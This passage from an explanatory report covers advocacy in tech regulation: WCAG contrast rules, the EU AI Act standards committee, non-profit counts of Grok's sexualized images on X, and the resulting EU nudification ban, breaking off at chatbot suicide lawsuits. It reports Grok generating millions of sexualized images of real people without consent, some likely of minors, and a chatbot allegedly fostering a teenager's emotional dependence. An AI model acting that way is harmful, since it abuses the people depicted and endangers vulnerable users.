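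European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, whether a government or a company makes them. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group that is also suing CNAF, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, partly about automated decisions that locked drivers out of the platform. In August 2026 the Dutch authority, working with CNIL, fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers, according to CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*.

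The drivers knew that Uber had locked them out, whereas rejected job applicants often don't know whether an algorithm rejected them. The group also didn't have to get Uber's records itself, because regulators could demand them. Even with these advantages, the case took six years. The fine goes to the Dutch treasury, so drivers must claim compensation for lost earnings separately.

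## Writing technical standards: web accessibility and the EU AI Act

Derek Mobley's lawyers have to persuade a court that Workday's software treats older applicants unfairly, and no statute defines how large a difference between age groups is too large. A technical standard can provide that kind of detail, and it can become binding, unlike the guidance that Duchenne families drafted for the FDA.

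Disability organizations have helped write the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a technical standard, since the 1990s. Consumer, worker and rights groups are now trying to help write standards for the European Union's AI Act, but they have less say and the subject is harder.

### A rule that anyone can test

Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads a web page aloud. If an online shop shows a photograph of a coat without a text description, the program has nothing useful to read out. Others can see the page but can't read pale grey text, or can't use a mouse.

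The guidelines come from the World Wide Web Consortium, the membership organization that publishes the web's technical specifications. It launched an accessibility program in 1997 with money from governments and technology companies, and published the first version of the guidelines in 1999. Contributors included university researchers, software engineers and staff of disability organizations such as Britain's Royal National Institute for the Blind. They worked largely in public, and anyone can read the guidelines for free.

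Since version 2.0, published in 2008, the guidelines have consisted of statements that a tester can check. Each statement belongs to level A (the most basic), AA or AAA (the most demanding), and laws usually require levels A and AA.

One AA rule concerns contrast. Ordinary text must have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, calculated as follows:

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

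L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 the luminance of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on a white page scores 1.05 / 0.05, or 21. Screens usually have 256 shades of grey, numbered from 0 (black) to 255 (white). On a white page, text in shade 118 scores 4.54 and passes, while text in shade 119 scores 4.48 and fails. Hardly anyone could tell these shades apart, but a designer, a campaigner and a judge using the formula would all get the same result.

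The working group derived the 4.5 to 1 ratio from older display standards, which recommended 3 to 1 for people with normal vision. It multiplied that by 1.5 to make up for the contrast sensitivity that people with 20/40 vision typically lose, which is about the eyesight of an average 80-year-old. People with 20/80 vision need about 7 to 1, and the group put that ratio in level AAA, which few laws require. So even this rule involves a judgement about whom to serve, but the disagreement was narrow, and a designer can fix most failures by choosing a darker grey.

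### Target's website and the law

In February 2006 the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organization, and Bruce Sexton, a blind student, sued the retailer Target. They complained that images on Target's website lacked text descriptions and that customers needed a mouse to complete a purchase. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans discrimination in places such as shops and does not mention websites, so Target argued that the law did not apply to its website.

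In September 2006 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel let much of *National Federation of the Blind v. Target* continue. She held that the law covered Target's website to the extent that its barriers kept blind people from enjoying what the physical stores offered. This reasoning would not have helped plaintiffs suing a company with no stores.

Target settled in 2008 without admitting it had broken the law. It set up a $6 million fund for blind Californians who had tried to use the site, promised to make the site work with screen readers, and agreed to let the federation test it for three years. Target also paid the federation for the testing. Taking money from the company being tested is normally a warning sign, but this payment was part of a court-approved settlement, and the federation's own members would soon have noticed if the site didn't work.

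A settlement binds only the parties, so legislators and regulators had to write the guidelines into law. The US government adopted version 2.0 for its own agencies' websites in 2017. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted a rule requiring state and local governments to meet levels A and AA of version 2.1, according to *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments*, a notice from CTAS, a Tennessee agency that advises counties. No federal regulation makes the guidelines the standard for private businesses in general.

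The EU went further with its 2016 directive on public bodies' websites, which relies on a European standard, EN 301 549, that incorporates the guidelines' A and AA rules. The European Accessibility Act extended accessibility duties to many private services, including online shops, from 28 June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*).

American local governments were due to start complying with the Department of Justice's web accessibility rule in April 2026. Four days before the first deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) extended the deadlines by a year. Governments serving 50,000 people or more now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028. The health department had a similar rule for the organizations it funds, with deadlines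 of May 2026 and May 2027. Those had not changed when the law firm Reed Smith wrote *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*.

### Most home pages still fail

WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, uses an automated tool each year to test the home pages of a million popular websites. In 2026, 95.9% of them had at least one detectable failure, up from 94.8% in 2025, according to WebAIM's report as quoted in Accesibilidad en la Web's *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2026* (2026). WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1.

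The failure rate in 2019 was 97.8%. The web designer Matthias Ott (2026) suggests in *This, Still Not for Everyone* that a statistician would probably call such small changes normal variation. A change of a whole percentage point among a million pages is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it might be due to a change in which sites made the list.

The failure rate makes the web look worse than it is in one respect, because a single error is enough for a page to fail and the average page in 2025 had 1,257 elements. Almost a quarter of pages had five errors or fewer. But the tool also misses many problems. For example, it can detect when an image has no description but often can't detect when a description is inaccurate.

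The most common accessibility failure in 2025 was low-contrast text, which WebAIM (2025) found on 79.1% of home pages. Most home pages were therefore breaking one of the easiest rules to test and follow. A clear standard makes violations easy to prove, but someone still has to enforce it.

Legal duties probably help. For more than two decades, US law has required federal agencies to make their websites accessible. Home pages with a .gov address averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 49.8 for .com addresses and 71.2 for shopping sites. The comparison is imperfect because a shop's page may be more complicated than a government office's and carry more advertising, which is also associated with more errors.

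### How the AI Act uses standards

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have proper risk management, suitable data and adequate accuracy. It leaves most of the detail to standards:

1. The European Commission asks standards bodies to write standards on a list of subjects. For high-risk AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies.
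2. Experts write drafts in a joint committee called JTC 21, which the two associations set up in 2021.
3. The national bodies, such as France's AFNOR, collect public comments and vote.
4. The Commission checks the result against the Act and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, EU law presumes that a company that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

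Lawyers call the last step the presumption of conformity. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then work out for itself how to satisfy the Act and persuade a regulator that it has. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so the standard may be the most specific rule they have to meet.

EU laws on accessibility, toys and machinery use the same approach. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the AI Act is the first law to use it for fundamental rights. The observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, considers this a mistake. Its researcher Bram Vranken told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policymaking on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic".

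### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages. It found 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
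| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the experts counted. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM. The count is incomplete, since the committee had more than 200 registered experts. It may also include too many consultants, because they have a good reason to advertise their committee work to clients.

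The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) that industry was still the majority. The observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission cited a questionnaire showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

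The Commission's reply doesn't mention how many members answered the questionnaire, and the results are on an internal platform. The questionnaire came from the committee's inclusiveness group, which a trade union representative chairs, so civil society members may have been keener to respond. The two counts could also differ because of how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants in the observatory's count were independents, the companies' share would be 38%. A consultant's independence depends on who is paying, and members don't have to declare their clients.

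Headcounts are a poor guide to influence. An officer on one national committee told the observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A multinational can also join the national committee of every country where it has a branch. One expert described hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager.

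National committees decide how their countries vote, and they include few advocates. Civil society accounted for 4% of the members of the AI committee at AFNOR, the French standards body, and two of the 89 members of Britain's committee.

### What the advocates do there

A 2012 EU regulation gives four publicly funded organizations the right to take part in European standards work, but not to vote. They represent consumers (ANEC), workers (the European Trade Union Confederation, or ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small businesses (SBS). ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. ETUC runs the inclusiveness group, and SBS leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. ECOS mostly follows the work without taking an active part. The children's rights group 5Rights and the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit also take part, as does Equinet, a network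 of public equality bodies.

The Commission rightly points out that this is far more than the usual turnout for a product safety law. It also argues that the work needs people who know how companies build AI systems, and that companies will have to use the standards. A committee without them could easily write tests that nobody can carry out.

The largest companies lost at least one argument in the committee. Technology companies had pushed for JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. But that standard treats "risk" as risk to the organization, whereas the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert involved told the observatory that the international definition would have let a company weigh its profits against human rights. Members of JTC 21 objected, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable.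 The committee wrote its own, but the dispute delayed the start by more than a year.

Outsiders can't tell how much the advocates contributed to this, because the minutes are confidential. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids members to reveal other attendees' identities or employers. In their defense, the two bodies wrote in a reply that the Commission attached to its own that every draft goes out for public comment. They added that they had done more than usual to keep people informed about AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The Commission said that publishing preparatory documents would harm the two bodies' commercial interests.

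Public comment is useful, but it comes after the committee has settled on a text. Technical work can be done with less secrecy. The web accessibility guidelines, for example, list the working group's members and their employers.

In a letter to the European Commission, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote that important questions about transparency remained open (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent, but she can't compel it to do so (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

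Two other non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, have had more success in court. In a case about toy safety standards, the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them, but not drafts or minutes. Advocates outside the committee can therefore read the final standards for free but can't see the arguments behind them.

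### What it costs to take part

Joining a national committee usually means paying a membership fee, and experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. These costs are minor for a multinational. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the committee's documents, while some company experts had been writing standards for twenty years.

Time is probably the biggest burden. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC called attending the meetings and consolidating feedback on the drafts "a full-time job." About a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled international standards, which a different committee writes. The four organizations have no automatic right to join that committee. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer federation BEUC, said that attending both committees would double the resources a group needs.

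The EU funds much of this work. Its average annual grants are €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. These grants cover standards of every kind, not only AI. The Commission cites an evaluation which found that EU money mostly offset the organizations' costs, while the observatory writes that the funding is often insufficient. Both may be right, because a grant can cover every meeting a group attends and still leave it without the staff to attend others.

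This arrangement avoids the problem of the pain groups, which depended on the companies whose products they discussed. ANEC and BEUC depend partly on the EU, but they have still criticized its rules. In January 2024 they proposed changes to the 2012 regulation in *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’*, which disclosed their EU funding on the cover.

However, public money for groups in Brussels doesn't secure the votes of countries such as France or Germany. ETUC published a brochure, *Trade Union Access to National Standardisation Committees* (2023), to help its members at the national level. A union that wants to influence its country's vote still has to find someone with the time and technical knowledge to sit on its national committee.

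### How much bias is acceptable

Even with enough money and seats, advocates would still face the question of how much risk is acceptable, which experts can't answer for them. The AI Act requires the risks remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" without specifying how much risk that allows. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied the Act, interviewed experts and civil society groups, and concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to resolve the hard legal and political questions that such requirements raise.

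The hiring program passes 30% of men on to an interview but only 27% of equally qualified women. A standard modelled on the contrast rule would set a maximum gap, say two percentage points, and the program would fail. For each percentage point of the gap, 100 out of every 10,000 women lose an interview. A statistician can work that out, but not how many lost interviews are acceptable or how much a company should have to spend to prevent them.

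The committee would first have to agree on what to measure. Suppose a job requires a licence, and 500 of 1,000 male applicants and 400 of 1,000 female applicants have one. A program that passes exactly the applicants with a licence makes no mistakes, but it passes 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The gap is ten percentage points among all applicants and zero among those who qualify. Someone who thinks the licence is hard for women to get will prefer the first measure, and an employer will prefer the second. Choosing between them is a much more political decision than deciding how much contrast an 80-year-old needs to read a web page.

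A committee that works by consensus can avoid deciding how much bias is acceptable by writing a procedure instead. The standard might tell each company to choose a measure of bias, set its own limit, test the system and keep a record. Suppose one company sets its limit at five points, finds a gap of three and files the result. It has met the standard. A more careful competitor sets its limit at one point, finds a gap of 1.5 and has to fix its software, even though twice as many women lose an interview because of the first company's software.

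Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, warned of this outcome. He told the observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" and the harm might still be there. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, also said that the usual focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

It is reasonable for a standard to set a procedure rather than a single limit, because one limit could hardly suit both hiring software and a program that looks for tumours. A record is also much better than nothing, since the company would have to compare its applicants and a regulator could then ask for the results. A company that follows the standard could still lose a discrimination case, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act.

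The Commission can also refuse to cite a weak standard. Its checklist requires clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, tests that others can reproduce, and requirements for the product rather than the company. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main complaints was about the level of detail in the technical requirements. The checklist should rule out the laxest procedures, but it doesn't settle how strict the limit should be, because a standard that allowed a gap of ten points would still be clear and easy to test.

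Giorgi accepts that standards are a sensible place for technical details, which would make laws even more complicated, but she does not want private organizations deciding about fundamental rights. That seems right. Legislators could set limits for particular uses, such as hiring, or leave them to the courts. In the meantime, advocates on the committee would do better to press for companies to report results for men and women separately, using a measure that the standard prescribes. They could win that without first agreeing on how much bias is too much, and regulators could then compare the figures across companies.

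### One standard, and a delay

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission cited the first standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. JTC 21 was still working on the rest.

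EN 18286, the quality management standard that replaced the international one, covers how a company organizes its work, as the relevant article of the Act requires. Job applicants would benefit more from the missing standards on data, bias and accuracy.

The Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the Act, gave companies more time by postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to August 2028. It cites the missing standards as one reason. Some of the observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of delaying the standards on purpose, but they offered no proof. Part of the delay came from the effort to get a better definition of risk. Advocates who hold out for a stricter standard therefore risk leaving people without its protection for longer.

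If CEN and CENELEC deliver unsatisfactory standards, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Advocates can also reach the Commission through the forum that advises it on the Act. On 16 November the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, as one of its two chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The other chair comes from an AI company.

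The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers their makers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

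## Counting Grok's sexualized images, and the EU ban that followed

In 2026, the EU took about five months to agree on a ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to undress people in photographs. It is still waiting for most of the AI Act standards it requested in 2023. The demand for a ban came after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualized images on his social network X. Two non-profit groups estimated the number of images within weeks, without X's internal records.

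### What users asked Grok to do

Anyone on X can mention Grok's account in a reply, and the chatbot answers in the same public thread. In late December 2025, X added a feature that let users edit pictures this way. A stranger could reply to a woman's photograph asking Grok to show her in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the altered picture below the original.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that making such an image used to take more effort. Someone had to find a special app, upload a photograph, and publish the result somewhere else, whereas on X one reply did all of this.

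Use of Grok rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" about a picture of herself.

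### The counts

On 5 January, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, published the first large study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and, separately, 20,000 images Grok had generated. At least a quarter of the posts were requests for images. The group's later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026), wrongly describes all 50,000 posts as image requests.

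The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, published an estimate on 22 January, the same day as the Times. Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied a later period, after X had restricted the feature.

| Study | Period | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
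| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 images | People in sexual positions, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | 525,000 images | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 March | 50,041 conversations with an image | Requests for intimate images of a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

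The Times applied its 41% to the 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January. The resulting figure is lower than the Center's partly because it excludes men and children.

### From 20,000 images to three million

The Center's AI tool classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualized, and 101 of those as likely to show children, according to the results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok made about 4.6 million images in the period, so each sampled image represented about 231. Multiplying by 231 gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 likely to show children.

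A patient group can't scale up this way from a survey of its own members, because nobody knows how many patients stayed well. The Center knew the total number of images and drew its sample at random. With a sample of 20,000, chance could easily have moved the 65% by about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images overall. The figure for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 images in the sample. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

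A bigger sample would not correct the tool's mistakes. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), a news article, gives the tool's F1 score as 95%. This score combines precision (the share of flagged images that were sexualized) and recall (the share of sexualized images that the tool flagged). If both were 95%, about 650 false alarms would have cancelled out about as many misses, and the total would be right. But a tool with 100% recall and about 90% precision would get the same score, and then only 59% of the images would have been sexualized. If precision were 100% and recall about 90%, the true share would be 72%. The total could therefore be between about 2.7 and 3.3 million, even with a perfect sample.

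Classifier errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. The Delft researchers' model flagged 2,643 conversations, but a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526, so 42% of the flags were false alarms. The model missed very few real cases, but about 97% of the conversations were harmless, and even a small error rate among so many produces a lot of false alarms. Images of children were rarer still in the Center's sample, at one in 200, so the accuracy of the 23,000 estimate depends on how accurately those 101 images were checked.

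In AI Forensics' sample, Google's Gemini model classified about 400 images, or 2%, as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but many of these were ordinary pictures. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, less than a third of the Center's number in a sample of the same size. The samples covered different days, and deciding from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19 is partly guesswork.

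### Consent

None of the three January counts established whether anyone had consented. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from images of people the software had invented, which its count would also have included.

AI Forensics had some indirect evidence. About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. But these posts included questions to Grok as well as requests for images.

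Fontana and colleagues read the requests and found that in 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, users wrote as if they were the person in the picture. In the other 1,469, they wrote about someone else. Most of those people probably hadn't agreed to the images, though the researchers note that the wording of a request can't prove whether they had.

People who repeated the Center's figures often dropped these qualifications. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all 3 million images non-consensual. The legal scholar Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center's number was an estimate that could be too high, and its definition included swimwear, so some of the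 images may not have been illegal.

The scale of the problem doesn't depend on these details. The Times used different models and a sample 26 times as large, counted only sexualized images of women, and still estimated 1.8 million.

### Restrictions and investigations

X limited image generation on Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January. Paying users had made 22% of the images before the change. AI Forensics complained that X had in effect turned the feature into a premium product. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

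The restrictions largely worked. By 13–14 January, AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of the images, down from about half. Comparing the Center's 65% with the Delft researchers' 3% would exaggerate the improvement, because the Delft study counted only explicit requests for intimate images of real people. The Delft study also found such images throughout its five weeks. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so X could have prevented many of them by suspending a few accounts. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. A coalition of 28 women's groups and other non-profits had asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores, but neither had done so by late January.

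Governments had already begun to act:

- **2 January:** French authorities opened an investigation after complaints from two members of parliament.
- **8 January:** The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of 2026.
- **12 January:** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.
- **14 January:** California's attorney general opened an investigation.
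- **26 January:** The Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The European Commission is examining whether X did so before it deployed Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

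Neither the Commission nor Ofcom had announced a finding or a fine over the images by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that in October the regulator narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but must first issue provisional findings and let the company respond. Ofcom had decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

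### The ban

About 50 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in January to ban nudification apps, and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said she was considering it, European Newsroom reported. The Digital Omnibus, a bill to postpone parts of the AI Act, was already before Parliament, so supporters could add the ban to it instead of waiting for a new law. Two committees backed the amended bill on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, according to Eunews. Parliament and the member states agreed on the text in May, and Parliament gave final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026)). Many of the abstentions may have been unrelated to the nudification ban, because the bill also postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

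The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban extends to systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images, so a company can break the rule even if its product has other uses (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026).

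The ban's wording is much narrower than the studies' definitions. The Center counted a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini as sexualized, and AI Forensics counted it as minimal attire, but such a picture probably doesn't show "intimate parts" in the legal sense. The ban may therefore leave out many of the images that made the totals so large. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws limited to sexually explicit images would not address such harm, including harm from pictures that remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

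Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the ones it had. The objection is strong in X's case, since the DSA already required the platform to deal with these risks. But AI Forensics notes that the DSA did not cover Grok's own website and app, where users could make more explicit images in private. The ban does cover them, if regulators enforce it. While the bill was going through Parliament, Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* warned that enforcement powers were still missing.

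### Whether the counts made a difference

The Center published its estimate on 22 January, too late to have caused the first official actions. By then X had restricted the feature twice, two countries had blocked Grok, and Parliament was already pushing for a ban. AI Forensics published earlier, but still three days after the French investigation began.

Press reports and victims' complaints came first. Deutsche Welle reported on the images on 3 January, in Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026), and by 6 January governments around the world were protesting, according to Chan's *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (2026). Officials did not need statistics to condemn the images. A Commission spokesman said, "This is not spicy. This is illegal," and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, later called the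 use of Grok to make them "disgusting".

Politicians also had personal reasons to care. The Center's sample included a sexualized image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures in its images, about a third of them political figures, though it didn't say how many of those pictures were sexualized. There is no direct evidence that this personal risk decided any votes, though it would be natural for lawmakers to move faster on a harm that could happen to them. Michael McNamara, who led the work on the bill for Parliament's civil liberties committee, said citizens expected a ban (European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*).

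Official documents rarely mention the studies. Ofcom wrote that it was acting on "widespread reports", and the European Parliament's *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), a briefing for a January debate, also referred only to "reports". The Commission's summary of its investigation names no study. The US House Judiciary Committee put the Times article, with both estimates, into the record of a February hearing, so the figures reached Congress, but this doesn't show that anybody relied on them. Ofcom also collected its own evidence by testing Grok in February and March with accounts it controlled.

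The counts were probably more useful for showing that the problem lay with the product. On 3 January Musk promised consequences for "anyone using Grok to make illegal content", which put the blame on individual users. That might have been fair if one image in a thousand had been sexualized, but when half or more are, the company has a problem with its product. The DSA covers risks of that kind, so the studies could still help the Commission's case. Journalists were still quoting the Center's figures when the committees voted in March.

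AI Forensics also examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organization that reports illegal content to platforms. Platforms must handle its reports first. Investigators can follow up individual images, which they can't do with a percentage or an estimate of 23,000, because neither identifies any child.

### Why outsiders could count

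Grok's images appeared in public posts, each with a date, an author and usually the request that had produced the image. Researchers could therefore collect a sample and check it by hand without needing victims to come forward.

The method works only when the harm is publicly visible. Nobody outside xAI could make a similar estimate for Grok's own app. Private conversations with other chatbots and the scores that hiring programs give applicants are just as hard to sample.

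The DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), a platform must let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, study data that is already public. Under Article 40(4), researchers can also seek private data:

1. They apply to a national regulator with a project on risks to society in the EU.
2. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure.
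3. If it approves, it requests the data from the platform.
4. The platform can ask for changes to the request, for example to protect trade secrets, and the regulator decides.

The second route opened only in October 2025, two months before the Grok images. Even the first has been difficult to use on X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission has since approved the company's plan for complying. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, from studying sexualized images on the platform beyond those made by Grok.

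The Delft researchers went through X's website instead. They set up ten accounts to visit Grok's page at random times and read about 60,000 recent conversations a day. They used several accounts because X might have blocked a single one that made so many requests. Research like this should not have to depend on the company not noticing.

Extending these rights to AI companies and to employers' hiring software would make statistical harms much easier to find. It would also expose sensitive information about people who never agreed to take part, so researchers would need to work with anonymous records or inside a secure system. The DSA's vetting procedure is a reasonable model for that.

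### Pressure on the researchers

X sued the Center in July 2023, claiming that it had broken the law when it collected data for reports on hate speech. X also blamed the reports for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X's appeal was still pending in January 2026. The Center kept publishing during the case. *The anti-hate group that Elon Musk sued released a new report* (Jones, 2023) covers one of its studies, on racist posts. A smaller group might have stopped, since even a successful defence takes money and time. Companies can also burden their critics without suing them, as OpenAI did with subpoenas.

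On 23 December 2025, days before the surge in Grok images, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, and two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Ahmed, a US permanent resident, sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The measures would give any researcher with a visa a reason to avoid the subject, although they can't have been retaliation for the Grok study, which did not yet exist.

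The government says these groups press American companies to suppress lawful opinions, and it objects to the DSA on similar grounds. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Justice Department backed X's challenge to the €120 million fine in the EU's General Court, and that a senior official accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". Besides doing research, the Center urges advertisers to leave platforms, and internal documents that the journalists Paul Thacker and Matt Taibbi published in 2024 listed "Kill Musk's Twitter" among its priorities. Critics can fairly say that an organization with that aim had a motive to choose a broad definition of "sexualized".

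This is a good reason to check the Center's work, which can partly be done by comparing it with the other counts. Judging by those, the Center seems to have used a broad definition but not to have invented the problem. AI Forensics might share some of the Center's views on regulation, since it gets core grants from Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation. But the Times doesn't campaign for platform rules, and its estimate was also in the millions. The censorship argument is also weaker here than in disputes over political speech, because in 2025 Congress itself made it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI.

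## Lawsuits against AI companies over chatbot deaths and future catastrophe

Researchers could count Grok's images because X published them, but conversations with chatbots are usually private. When someone dies, the family may be able to open the account and read the conversations. Several American families have done this and then sued, claiming that a chatbot contributed to their relative's suicide.

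In November 2026 four non-profits asked a California court to stop five AI developers from building more capable models, because they fear a catastrophe. The non-profits must first show that they are entitled to sue. Unlike the families, who have to prove what caused a death, they must then persuade a judge to act before the worst harm they fear has happened.

### The Garcia and Raine families

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented personalities. Dawn reported that his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. She also sued Google and the app's two founders, who had worked at Google before starting the company and later returned there, as Nolan (2026)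 explains in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

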